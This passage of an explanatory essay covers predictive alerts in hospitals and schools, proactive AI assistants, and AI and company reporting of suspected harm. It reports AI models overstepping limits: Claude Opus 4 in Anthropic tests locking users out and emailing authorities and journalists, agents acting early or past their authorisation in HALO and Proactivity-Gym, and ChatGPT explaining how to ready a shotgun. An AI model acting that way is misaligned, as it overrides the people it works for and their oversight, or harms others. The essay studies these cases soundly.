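| Treat patients expected to do well | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients expected to do well | Treat everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The flagged patients at the start of this section belong in the first row. Treating them prevented 30 cases and lowered the AUC from 0.70 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. These rules hold only when the model divides patients into two groups and the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody. Real hospitals already treated some patients, and an AUC can also fall because the model works badly on new patients.

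Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that poor results like those of Epic's first sepsis model may need a second look for this reason. By preventing sepsis, successful alerts could explain part of the result, but probably not much. If the model had flagged half of all future sepsis cases, its alerts would have had to prevent half of the flagged cases to lower the measured share to 33%. None of the sepsis trials found an effect near that size.

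### A dropout score in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department predicted whether each public school pupil in the middle grades would finish high school on time. The Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts about each pupil and their school, including test scores, family income and race. It labelled about 11% of pupils high-risk and 6% moderate-risk. School counsellors used the labels mainly to decide which new pupils to help first.

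*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked the predictions for about 215,000 pupils. On-time graduation rates were 97% for pupils labelled low-risk, 83% for moderate-risk and just under 70% for high-risk. The AUC was 0.80, so the system ranked pupils well. But if the labels had led to effective help, more high-risk pupils would have graduated, and the ranking would have looked less accurate.

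The researchers tested whether the label helped by comparing pupils just above and just below the cutoff between moderate and high risk, a method called regression discontinuity. The system predicted each pupil's chance of graduating, added a margin of about three points and applied the high-risk label if the result was below 78.5%. A pupil at 78.4% is practically the same as one at 78.6%, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would be the effect of the label.

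Pupils just inside the high-risk group were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of almost 12, so there may have been no gain at all. A gain of five points would be valuable, about the same as the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere also had disappointing results. One trial in 73 schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no effect on the other outcomes it measured.

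The scores greatly underestimated pupils' chances of graduating on time. White pupils given about a 35% chance did so about 80% of the time. If the label raised graduation rates by only about five points, successful help can't explain that 45-point gap. Non-white pupils who graduated at the same 80% rate had scores near 60%. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore have reached white pupils before non-white pupils who were equally likely to drop out. The overall AUC does not reveal this bias.

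Schools may also have had no effective help to offer. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department recommended that schools act first on high-risk pupils, but it did not prescribe what they should do or systematically record what they did. Without that record, nobody can tell whether schools gave help that didn't work or gave none.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state hardly needed scores for individual pupils, since five schools accounted for 10% of all its dropouts. The state could have used data on schools and districts alone to find a group just as suitable for help, at lower cost. In an interview with The Markup, Perdomo called this a much more actionable way to raise graduation rates. Their argument depends on the assumption that help works equally well for every pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. If tutoring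 works only for pupils who are failing mathematics, a school would still need to identify those pupils.

### Measuring what would have happened without the alert

The hospital at the start of this section could test both its score and its alerts by keeping a random tenth of the alerts silent. About 40% of the patients with silent alerts would deteriorate, compared with 10% of those whose alerts staff saw. The 40% rate would show that the score is accurate, and the gap between the two rates would show that the alerts work. A developer could also safely retrain the model on the unflagged patients and the silent cases, counting each silent case ten times.

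Randomising individual patients can hide part of the benefit if the same staff care for both groups, because nurses who learn from the alerts may watch their other patients more closely. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend giving the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, and comparing how all their patients fare. The Saudi trial did something similar with wards.

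A hospital that can't run a trial can compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold, as the Wisconsin study did with pupils. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison at Stanford Hospital, where Epic's deterioration score runs from 0 to 100. When a patient's score reached 65, the software alerted the patient's nurse and doctor, who met to discuss what might be going wrong. Among about 950 patients within seven points of the threshold, the alert reduced the chance of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.8 to 20.1. Among patients whose scores had stayed hidden, the same comparison found no clear change in these outcomes at 65, which supports the conclusion that the alert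 caused the reduction.

Fewer rapid response calls may not mean healthier patients, because nurses have less need to call the team if the alert has already brought a doctor to the bedside. The Stanford study counted these calls as bad outcomes, whereas they were the treatment in the study by Nahass and colleagues. Deaths are a clearer measure, and the estimated effect on them at Stanford was close to zero, though with a margin of about six points either way. The method also measures the alert's effect only on patients who score near 65, and the effect on a patient who scores 90 could be quite different.

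Another approach is to change what the model predicts. Zezulka and Genin argue that models used to allocate help should predict what would happen to a person under each available choice. For each pneumonia patient, the model would predict the risk of death if the hospital admits them and the risk if it sends them home. In the radiotherapy example, it would predict a 60% chance of survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, with or without treatment. For patients with fast-growing tumours, it would predict 40% with treatment and 20% without. Doctors could then see that the centre's policy treats the wrong people.

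A model that predicts how patients would do under each of two choices needs evidence about both. If a hospital has always admitted asthmatic patients, its data can't show how they would do at home. The developer has to find hospitals that made different choices and account for their reasons, or rely on a randomised trial. These counterfactual predictions are therefore harder to check than ordinary ones, but they bear directly on a doctor's decision to admit a patient or send them home.

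### Whether a hospital may withhold an alert

When a hospital keeps an alert silent, a computer has identified a patient who may be dying and the hospital has chosen not to tell the doctor. The patient has usually not agreed to this and may not know about it. To many people this looks like using a sick person to improve software. Gallo and colleagues list such ethical concerns, along with cost and technical difficulty, among the reasons hospitals may find trials impractical.

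Supporters of trials can reply that nobody yet knows whether a new alert helps. Patients whose alerts are hidden from staff still receive the usual care, while those whose alerts are visible risk unnecessary treatment. A hospital that turns on an untested alert for everyone is also experimenting on its patients, but without a comparison group to show whether the alert harmed them. Few hospitals can train all their staff at once, so introducing the alert to wards in random order makes patients wait no longer than an ordinary rollout would.

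This reply becomes weaker as evidence of a benefit accumulates. Suppose a hospital with 40,000 admissions a year permanently withheld alerts for one patient in 20 to keep its records accurate. If the Saudi estimate of one life saved per 206 admissions is right, about ten more patients would die each year, which would be hard to justify to their families. The hospital could instead compare a new version of the alert with the current one, so that every patient has some protection.

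The hospital could also limit silent alerts to patients close to the threshold. If it set the threshold by weighing the benefits of alerts against their drawbacks, the two nearly balance there, so a patient who misses an alert loses little on average. The hospital would learn whether to raise or lower the threshold, but nothing new about its sickest patients, for whom withholding a needed alert would do the most harm.

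## AI assistants that act before they are asked

An AI assistant that helps without being asked is also acting on a forecast. It predicts that its user wants something, such as a meeting added to their calendar, and if it is wrong, it may interrupt them or change something they wanted left alone. Unlike a flood agency, it can check its prediction by asking the user, who usually knows the answer.

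*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, describes LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. It learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them related to scheduling. Based on this estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to check.

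### Two thresholds for a calendar assistant

To choose between these options, Horvitz gave every outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good it is for the user. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ask first | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| Act | 1 | 0.3 |

If p is the probability that the user wants to schedule something, the expected utilities are:

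- Do nothing: 0.5p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.5p
- Ask first: 0.85p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.05p
- Act: p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.7p

Doing nothing and asking are equally good when 0.1 = 0.45p, which gives a threshold of 22%. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.6 = 0.75p, which gives 80%. LookOut should therefore do nothing below 22%, ask between 22% and 80%, and act above 80%. If it couldn't ask, it should do nothing below 58% and act above that.

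LookOut should ask the user only when the answer would improve its choice by more than the question would annoy the user. At a 50% chance that the user wants help, doing nothing is worth 0.75 and acting is worth 0.65. Asking is worth 0.875, because the answer would let LookOut make the right choice, which is worth 1, and the annoyance would subtract 0.125 on average. At 95%, acting is already worth 0.965, so the answer could add at most 0.035, which is less than the annoyance would subtract. If questions were so annoying that asking was worth only 0.7 to a user who wanted help and 0.6 to one who didn't, LookOut should never ask.

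The thresholds also depend on what the user is doing. If the user is absorbed in other work, and an unwanted appointment window is worth 0.1 instead of 0.3, the threshold for acting rises from 80% to 84%. If the user is in a hurry, and missing a chance to help is worth 0.3 instead of 0.5, the threshold for asking falls from 22% to 15%. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

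Horvitz also studied when LookOut should offer help. People spent more time on longer emails before turning to the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help for those emails. If it couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it opened the most relevant week instead of guessing. These are sensible ways to reduce the harm from mistakes, but the paper describes a design and doesn't test whether LookOut saved anyone time.

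The calculation covers only the possibilities its designer thought of. LookOut estimates whether the user wants to schedule a meeting, but it cannot represent a user who is trying to avoid the sender. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, argue that an agent can be confident because its picture of the task leaves out something important. A higher threshold gives little protection against that kind of mistake.

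### Permission and the value of staying silent

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends Horvitz's approach to agents built on large language models. The agent can stay silent, ask, assist or act. Assisting means offering information, a suggestion or a draft that the user can reject. Acting means using tools, committing resources or changing something outside the conversation. A question can take more of the user's attention than a draft they can ignore, so the options don't form a simple scale from cautious to bold.

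An assistant that stays silent can still step in later, so Tang and colleagues include that option in the value of silence. This is the value of waiting from the first section. An assistant that expects an airline to cancel a flight may do better to wait an hour for the announcement if seats on later flights aren't running out. It should speak only if the best thing it could do now is worth more than waiting, which depends on how good its suggestion is and how likely the user is to need help.

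Tang and colleagues treat permission differently from these costs and benefits. The agent keeps a record of which actions the user has authorised, on which objects, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified event, such as the user giving or withdrawing consent, can change the record. Suppose a user has approved 20 grocery orders in a row, and the agent is 99% sure from those approvals that the user would welcome another. If the record doesn't cover that order, the agent can only ask.

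A permission record is a hard limit that applies no matter how high the probability is, unlike the threshold in the first section. Tang and colleagues add a second hard limit, which excludes any action with more than a set chance of causing severe harm. They also suggest separate levels of permission for reading, drafting, making reversible changes, contacting other people and making commitments that nobody can undo. A record like this takes the user some effort. If it is too narrow, the agent will keep asking for permission, and the user may start approving requests without reading them.

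It makes sense to allow agents more initiative when their actions are reversible. Kaur and colleagues draw on research about employees finding that initiative helps most where people can still correct missteps. They also warn that acting early can remove the evidence that the action was a mistake. If an agent declines an invitation because it predicts that the meeting will be a waste of time, the user may never find out that the meeting was useful. Similarly, a bank that refuses a loan may never find out that the applicant would have repaid it.

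### A preset trigger and an agent's own decision

Tang and colleagues' definition requires a proactive agent to introduce something that its instructions did not settle, such as when to act, what goal to pursue or what to commit to. A reminder that goes off at a time chosen by the user does not qualify, even though the computer starts the interaction. The agent must also have been free to stay silent, and it must choose based on its beliefs about the user and the likely consequences. Its aim must be a benefit that the user would endorse or that the user and agent share.

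By this definition, software that applied Bangladesh's activation rule would not be proactive, because people had fixed the rule in advance. An AI agent would be proactive if it decided whether a borderline forecast was enough to declare readiness, as the monitoring team did in July 2020. It would also be proactive if it controlled the fund with no instruction except to help families threatened by floods.

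Developers can test a preset rule by running it over past records, as Hassan did for the Jamuna. But an agent that decides for itself may respond differently to two situations that look alike, so its developers have to observe its choices in many situations, including ones where it should do nothing.

### What deployed assistants do unprompted

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* called it the first step towards an assistant that makes progress even when the user isn't asking. Every night, Pulse researched topics suggested by the user's past chats, saved memories and feedback, and in the morning it showed the results as short summaries. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, someone who had asked about urban gardening might receive advice on which tomatoes to grow. Pulse could also read the user's Gmail and Google Calendar, but only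 if the user switched on "Allow proactive activity".

OpenAI warned that some suggestions would be unhelpful, such as tips for a project the user had already finished. Such a mistake wastes only a moment of the user's time, so even a weak forecast can justify a summary. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed with simulated users that outside parties such as sellers can also steer what a proactive agent proposes.

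OpenAI has since announced that it is retiring Pulse and moving its updates into scheduled tasks, which users set up themselves. It said that people find proactive features most useful when they can steer them, and that Pulse users had used tasks heavily. Users now control the timing, but ChatGPT can still choose the content if they make an open-ended request, such as OpenAI's suggested "daily suggestions based on my past chats and emails". Because a daily briefing arrives whether or not there is anything worth reporting, ChatGPT has less opportunity to send nothing.

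*Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two other always-on assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes, can run checks, send reminders and carry out tasks unprompted, but that they also mostly follow schedules and routines the user has defined.

Actions that change something are more likely to need approval. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that handles longer tasks across a user's apps and files and can run on a schedule. According to *ChatGPT Business Catatan Rilis* (2026), OpenAI's release notes for its business product, users can "approve important actions" while the agent works. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may ask for approval before it reads information from another service or completes an action there. The words "important" and "may" leave it unclear whether, for example, a routine reply sent in the user's name needs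 approval. A permission record of the kind that Tang and colleagues propose would have to specify this in advance.

### Preparing answers in idle time

Hu and colleagues built ProAct, a research system that works between a user's messages. It predicts what the user will need next and scores each prediction from 0 to 100 on relevance, timeliness, how much information ProAct lacks and how much the work would add. If the four scores average at least 60, it does the research. A second score determines whether ProAct interrupts the user with the result, saves it for a later reply or stores it silently. After a user schedules a project review, for example, ProAct might prepare an outline for the slides.

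The researchers tested ProAct in 200 invented scenarios. In each one, a simulated user works through a list of questions, some of them predictable from earlier ones. For example, someone who has just learned how much their employer adds to their pension will probably want to know how to enrol. If the assistant has already covered a question, the simulated user skips it.

ProAct anticipated 703 of the 1,572 predictable needs, or 45%. ProactiveAgent, an earlier method that the researchers adapted for comparison, proposed something on 69.6% of turns but anticipated only 32 of these needs.

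The difference in conversation length was much smaller. An assistant that only answered questions took an average of 8.1 turns to cover everything essential, compared with 7.1 for ProactiveAgent and 6.9 for ProAct. ProAct anticipated 22 times as many needs as ProactiveAgent but saved less than a quarter of a turn more. One reason is that the count continues until the assistant has covered the last essential need, so anticipating the others may not shorten the conversation.

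Preparation sometimes made results worse. In a scenario about conserving museum objects, the assistant that only answered questions covered all 14 of the user's needs, while ProAct covered seven. Hu and colleagues think the unrequested material ProAct provided may have crowded out more important answers. The test may also overstate ProAct's benefits, because it measures the simulated user's effort by counting questions, so irrelevant messages add nothing to the total. The main experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a language model judged the results.

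### Too early and too much

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports human judgments of newer models. The researchers created 50 fictional people with email, calendars, chats and payment accounts, and wrote 400 scenarios about them. In each scenario, the agent sees what has happened up to a given moment, can search the person's files and databases, and then takes one action or none. Twenty annotators assessed 8,000 responses from ten models, deciding whether each was acceptable and, if not, what was wrong.

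The table shows six of the ten models. All figures are percentages of a model's responses, and a response can be both too early and excessive.

| Model | Acceptable | Stayed silent | Too early | Too late | Excessive | Wrongly silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.9 | 30.1 | 10.5 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 31.8 | 10.9 | 3.9 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 65.3 | 3.6 | 21.4 | 6.9 | 14.6 | 0.9 |
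| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.6 | 2.6 | 24.3 | 8.3 | 16.1 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.8 | 3.9 | 27.6 | 6.1 | 19.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.8 | 2.5 | 26.3 | 9.4 | 14.8 | 0.1 |

Across all ten models, the annotators rejected 3,575 responses. In 61.2% of these, the agent had acted too early or gone further than the evidence or its authority allowed. In about 6%, it had wrongly stayed silent. The two best models stayed silent far more often than the other four in the table, and roughly three-quarters of their silences were correct.

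An assistant that intervenes more often can do better or worse than one that intervenes less. Pei and colleagues compared two Qwen models at 201 identical moments. The larger one intervened 27 percentage points more often, and its share of acceptable responses was 14 points higher. In a similar comparison at 623 moments, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its share of acceptable responses was 15 points lower. The results depended on whether the model could distinguish moments that called for intervention from those that didn't. Reminders from models that had read the relevant files were acceptable 59% of the time, compared with 41% for reminders from models that had not.

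A model could exceed a permission even when it knew the limits. In one scenario, the user had authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen 3.8 27B sent exactly that. Claude Opus 5.5 also found the restriction, but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning. Software that checked the message against the permission before sending it could have blocked it.

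Every scenario was built around a need, but an assistant that watches somebody all day will mostly see moments when they need nothing, so the percentages don't measure how often assistants would err in daily life. Each response had only one annotator, and the annotators came from similar backgrounds, so other users might accept more or less initiative.

### Correct work that costs trust

HALO judges each moment separately, so it can't show how an early mistake affects the days that follow. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, a test that measures this. It has ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten simulated days, with deadlines, limited computing power and simulated users who differ in how much they want the agent to do on its own. The researchers tested 23 combinations of nine models and the software that runs them as agents.

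Claude Opus 5 did best, scoring 65.1 out of 100 for finding and completing useful work. It chose correctly between urgent and deferrable work 51.7% of the time, while every other model scored below 20%. In 52.4% of cases, it also matched the user's preference for whether to prepare, suggest or carry out an action. The main experiments ran the models without extended reasoning. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol more reasoning, its work score rose from 50.0 to 58.9, but its measures of trust levelled off.

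Oh and colleagues also asked 30 people to read scenarios and choose between agents. Correct help that competed with the user's current work was accepted in 26.7% of answers, while help prepared overnight was accepted in 97.8%, even if it would need correcting in the morning. When an agent does the work and when it shows the results can therefore matter more than whether every detail is right.

In one scenario, a user tells the agent always to ask before it adds a study session to the calendar. The agent asks on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session and only then tells the user. The session suits the user's timetable, so the agent's only mistake is not asking. On average, participants' trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale after a lapse like this, and rose by only 1.27 when an agent went back to asking. In the threshold formula, this loss of trust belongs in C, the cost of acting,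 because it occurs even when the agent's forecast is right.

The participants were reading about somebody else's assistant, and people whose own assistant had saved them hours might forgive more. But the study shows a weakness in automated testing. Language models that graded the agents gave Claude Opus 5 more than 4.5 out of 5 for being understandable and competent, even though it misjudged how far to go almost half the time. A developer who relied on such grades could miss the behaviour that made human readers lose most of their trust in the agents.

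### Testing whether unrequested help is worth having

Most benchmarks for proactive agents score them on recorded or invented situations. An agent can score well on these and still interrupt frequently. Suppose an assistant decides once a minute, over an eight-hour day, whether to speak, and the user needs help at five of those 480 moments. The assistant speaks at four of the five and at 5% of the other 475. It is right about 95% of the time but interrupts needlessly about 24 times, or about three times an hour. An assistant that never spoke would be right 99% of the time. Tang and colleagues therefore want developers to report false interventions per hour and how early or late each useful one came.

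Benchmark labels may be wrong too. ProAgentBench, for example, assumes that people needed help when they opened an AI model. That leaves out anyone who needed help but didn't think to ask.

Even perfect predictions of who needs help would not prove that the help works. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks would fail without intervention. An agent predicts this well, correctly flagging 18 of them and wrongly flagging 16 of the other 80. If its interventions rescue six of the failing tasks but derail eight that were going well, the number of successes falls from 80 to 78. Tang and colleagues cite research in which a model predicted failures accurately, but intervening on its predictions lowered the success rate.

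Acceptance rates don't reliably measure whether an agent offers help at the right times, because they leave out the cases where it wrongly stays quiet and users have nothing to respond to. An agent can also raise its acceptance rate by approaching only easygoing users or by making "yes" the easiest button to press.

Tang and colleagues recommend randomised comparisons in real use, at moments when nobody knows whether the agent should make a suggestion or stay silent. A random draw decides whether it does. The agent should choose only among actions the user has already permitted. Researchers would compare how well the user's work went in both cases, and subtract the time spent reading, correcting and undoing what the agent did. They would also need to measure how long users took to resume what they were doing.

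As with police patrols, the agent should record how likely it was to speak each time, so that researchers can weight the results. Researchers will still learn nothing about situations in which the agent always stays silent.

Few studies of these assistants measure outcomes for real people. Of the 13 benchmarks and studies that Tang and colleagues compare, only two did. One observed 12 people using smart glasses for about an hour. The other covered 1,508 students over a semester, but kept their sessions anonymous, so nobody could track individual students. Randomising whether the assistant acts at a given moment would not fully solve this problem, because an unwelcome interruption on Monday can make a user ignore good advice on Thursday. To measure effects on trust, researchers would have to assign different versions of the assistant to different people and follow them for weeks.

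## AI systems and companies that report suspected harm

An AI assistant that isn't sure whether its user wants help can ask, but it can hardly ask a user it suspects of a crime for permission to report them. A mistaken report may also harm an innocent person. In tests that Anthropic published in May 2025, an AI model contacted the authorities on its own initiative. A month later, OpenAI staff reviewed a user's conversations about gun violence, and the company decided not to tell the police about the user, who later killed eight people.

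### A model that emailed the regulator

Anthropic described its tests in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The main finding, quoted by Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was that the model frequently took drastic steps when its users seemed to be doing something seriously wrong, it could run commands on a computer, and its instructions included a phrase such as "take initiative". These steps included locking users out of their systems and sending mass emails to journalists and police.

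In the system card's main example, the model worked for an invented drug company. It found files that appeared to show staff falsifying safety data from a clinical trial, and it emailed the US Food and Drug Administration. The files were its only evidence. It couldn't question the trial's doctors or find out whether the company's lawyers had already told the regulator. It also couldn't tell whether the files were genuine, and in fact Anthropic had written them for the test. Someone who wanted to damage a real company could also plant forged files.

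The instruction to take initiative made the model more likely to act but provided no evidence of fraud. Anthropic warned that such reports could be wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information, and advised users to be careful with such instructions.

Later tests confirm that wording and set-up affect how often agents report misconduct. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues staged misconduct in front of agents built on several companies' models. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. They rose substantially when the instructions urged the agent to act morally, and fell when the agent had more tools and a detailed workflow. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, reports low rates of undesirable behaviour in general. But a model can have a low overall rate and still report people often in the few situations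 that prompt it, so a company that gives an agent email access and tells it to act boldly needs to test that combination.

### Anthropic's rule against acting alone

Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, explains how its models should behave and why. It tells Claude to practically rule out, for now, reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic accepts that such a report could be right in principle if the misconduct is severe and Claude has tried everything else. But it doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet, and it notes that society has no established way of handling unauthorised reports from an AI.

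Claude may instead raise its concerns in the conversation, propose an alternative, ask for authorisation or refuse to take part. If it believes it should depart from what its users want, it should choose the most cautious option available. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude often knows little about the wider situation, can't always verify what it reads, and may be the target of deception. Many copies of the model can also repeat the same mistake. A model that carried out ten million tasks a day and wrongly accused someone in one of every 100,000 would make 100 false accusations daily.

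The rule will sometimes protect wrongdoers. A human employee with strong evidence of falsified safety data might have a duty to report it, and Anthropic concedes that its rule can depart from what an exemplary professional would do. If the only person who hears Claude's concern is the one committing the fraud, raising it may prompt them to hide the evidence. If Claude refuses to help, the fraudster at least has to do the work without it, and the refusal does little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

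### The account that OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

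OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for describing scenarios involving gun violence. Mother Jones (2026), an American magazine, reports that employees debated whether to notify the police. Company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, so OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company. OpenAI later confirmed to CP24 (2026), a Canadian news channel, that staff had considered a referral and decided against it.

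A rule that requires an imminent threat excludes many of the warnings that would leave time for a doctor, a relative or a school to help. Eight months before an attack, the attacker may not have chosen a date or even decided to go ahead.

By the time a threat is plainly imminent, a report may be too late. A man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 asked ChatGPT how to release a shotgun's safety catch about three minutes before the shooting began, according to chat logs that Mother Jones describes. No reviewer could have read the message and sent police in three minutes. ChatGPT could have refused to answer, but it explained how to ready the gun to fire. In earlier conversations, he had mentioned suicidal thoughts and asked what happens to school shooters in court and when the student union was busiest. Those messages left more time for a report, but each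 was weaker evidence that he planned an attack.

Banning an account can also deprive a company of the evidence it would need to reconsider its decision, because it no longer sees what the person is planning unless it recognises them when they return. Van Rootselaar had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. A threat assessment specialist told Mother Jones that people often get round bans and keep going. McQue (2026), in *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection*, reports on new court filings that quote Van Rootselaar's chats and accuse OpenAI of failing to alert the authorities despite internal warnings.

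### What OpenAI changed, and what Canada may require

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, set out the company's changes in a letter to Canadian ministers on 26 February. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help assess difficult cases. A case can qualify for referral even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. She wrote that under these rules OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered that account today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds.

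OpenAI had begun changing its referral rules in the months before the letter, so at least some of that work probably preceded the shooting. O'Leary does not mention any review of accounts the company had closed under the old rules. A company that loosens its criteria for reporting violence has a stronger reason to review old cases than flood planners have to test a new trigger on old river levels. The planners learn only how the trigger would have performed, while some of the people in the company's old cases may still be dangerous.

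OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). In September the province sued OpenAI in California, claiming that one phone call to the police could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Victims' families have also sued.

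The province's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026), a Canadian Press report. The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its replies could influence behaviour, so it may not settle whether OpenAI should have called the police.

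A federal bill, C-34, would require companies to disclose more about such decisions. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that regulated chatbot services would have to publish any procedure they have for alerting police to a risk of death or serious injury, and how often they use it. They would also have to direct users who express a wish to harm themselves or others to human support. By the firm's account, the bill would reveal each company's threshold without setting a common one. Eby wants a consistent national threshold for reporting people who plot or threaten violence, according to the radio station 620 CKRM. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee will turn to amendments in the new year.

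### Two kinds of mistake

| | Reporting an innocent user | Staying silent before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | The user, and perhaps their family | The victims and their families |
| What anyone can undo | Police can close the inquiry, but can't make the conversations private again | Nothing, for those who die |
| Who learns of the mistake | Often only the user and the police | The whole country, if investigators find the conversations |
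| What the company risks | A complaint and some loss of trust | Lawsuits, new laws and public anger |

The argument for a lower threshold is that an attack does far more harm than a mistaken police visit. Suppose it does 10,000 times as much harm, police can prevent one in five of the attacks they hear about, and reporting has no other downside. By the first section's formula, the company should report anyone whose chance of carrying out an attack is above 0.05%. If police can prevent only one attack in 100, the threshold is about 1%. Both figures are far below what most people would call a credible and imminent threat.

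Chatbot companies are also often the only ones who can report a threat. Other users can see and report a threatening post on social media, but almost nobody except the company can see a private conversation with a chatbot. Requiring a stated target, weapon and time before reporting also favours attackers who keep those details to themselves.

However, the calculation counts only the harm to the person reported, while a reporting policy affects every user. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, argues that mandatory reporting would require companies to monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that fits poorly with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. It adds that police reports are a last resort, and that safer product design could prevent some of these situations. Department of Justice Canada's legal statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists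 protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages.

Some people who are frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else. If they expect it to call the police, they may stop talking. The chatbot could then no longer steer them towards help, and the company would get no warning. If discouraging people from talking did 19 times as much harm as the mistaken visit itself, the threshold in the first calculation would rise from 0.05% to 1%. Nobody can set the threshold reliably without knowing how many people would stop talking and what would have happened to them.

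In August 2025, OpenAI said that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. But Mother Jones notes that suicidal feelings are a core factor in many mass shootings. A reviewer may therefore have to decide whether to direct a suicidal user to a helpline or report them to the police.

False reports could also overwhelm the police. Attackers are so rare that most reports would be about harmless people, as with the police lists in Chicago and Florida. OpenAI says ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day, so reporting one in ten million would produce more than 250 reports daily. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told The Canadian Press that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable", although she thinks some reporting duty deserves consideration (*Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple*,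 2026). Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police have often responded badly to genuine warnings.

Companies have a reason to report too much, as the last row of the table shows. A false report does them little harm, while a missed attack can bring ruinous lawsuits. An opinion article, The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, argues that vague duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to report even more. Publishing the number of reports, as the bill requires, would help show whether companies report too much, but only if the police also record how many reports were justified.

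### What human review adds

A person who reads a conversation that software has flagged as a threat can recognise a crime novel, a joke or a quotation. In Anthropic's test, a compliance officer could have checked whether the trial files were genuine before anyone emailed a regulator.

But people reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account too, and OpenAI still didn't report it. OpenAI's process resembled Bangladesh's flood trigger, with an automated alert followed by a stricter check. The second check in Bangladesh used a new forecast, while OpenAI's reviewers probably had little to go on beyond the conversations. They couldn't determine from those whether the user had access to a gun or whether anyone else was worried about her.

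Mother Jones reports that Van Rootselaar had been hospitalized involuntarily, and that police had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire. Police had also once removed guns from the house, which were later returned and were not the ones she used in the attack. The police knew this history but not what she had told ChatGPT, and OpenAI probably didn't know the history. The history and the chats together might have justified a visit that neither justified alone. The earlier contacts also weaken British Columbia's claim that a single call could have prevented the attack, because police already had several reasons for concern.

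Threat assessment teams, whose members have training in mental health and law enforcement, try to gather such information from several sources before deciding how to intervene. They could respond to a worrying conversation with an offer of treatment instead of an armed visit. But they can't begin without seeing the private conversation, and asking a teacher or an employer about someone can damage that person's reputation even if the team finds nothing.

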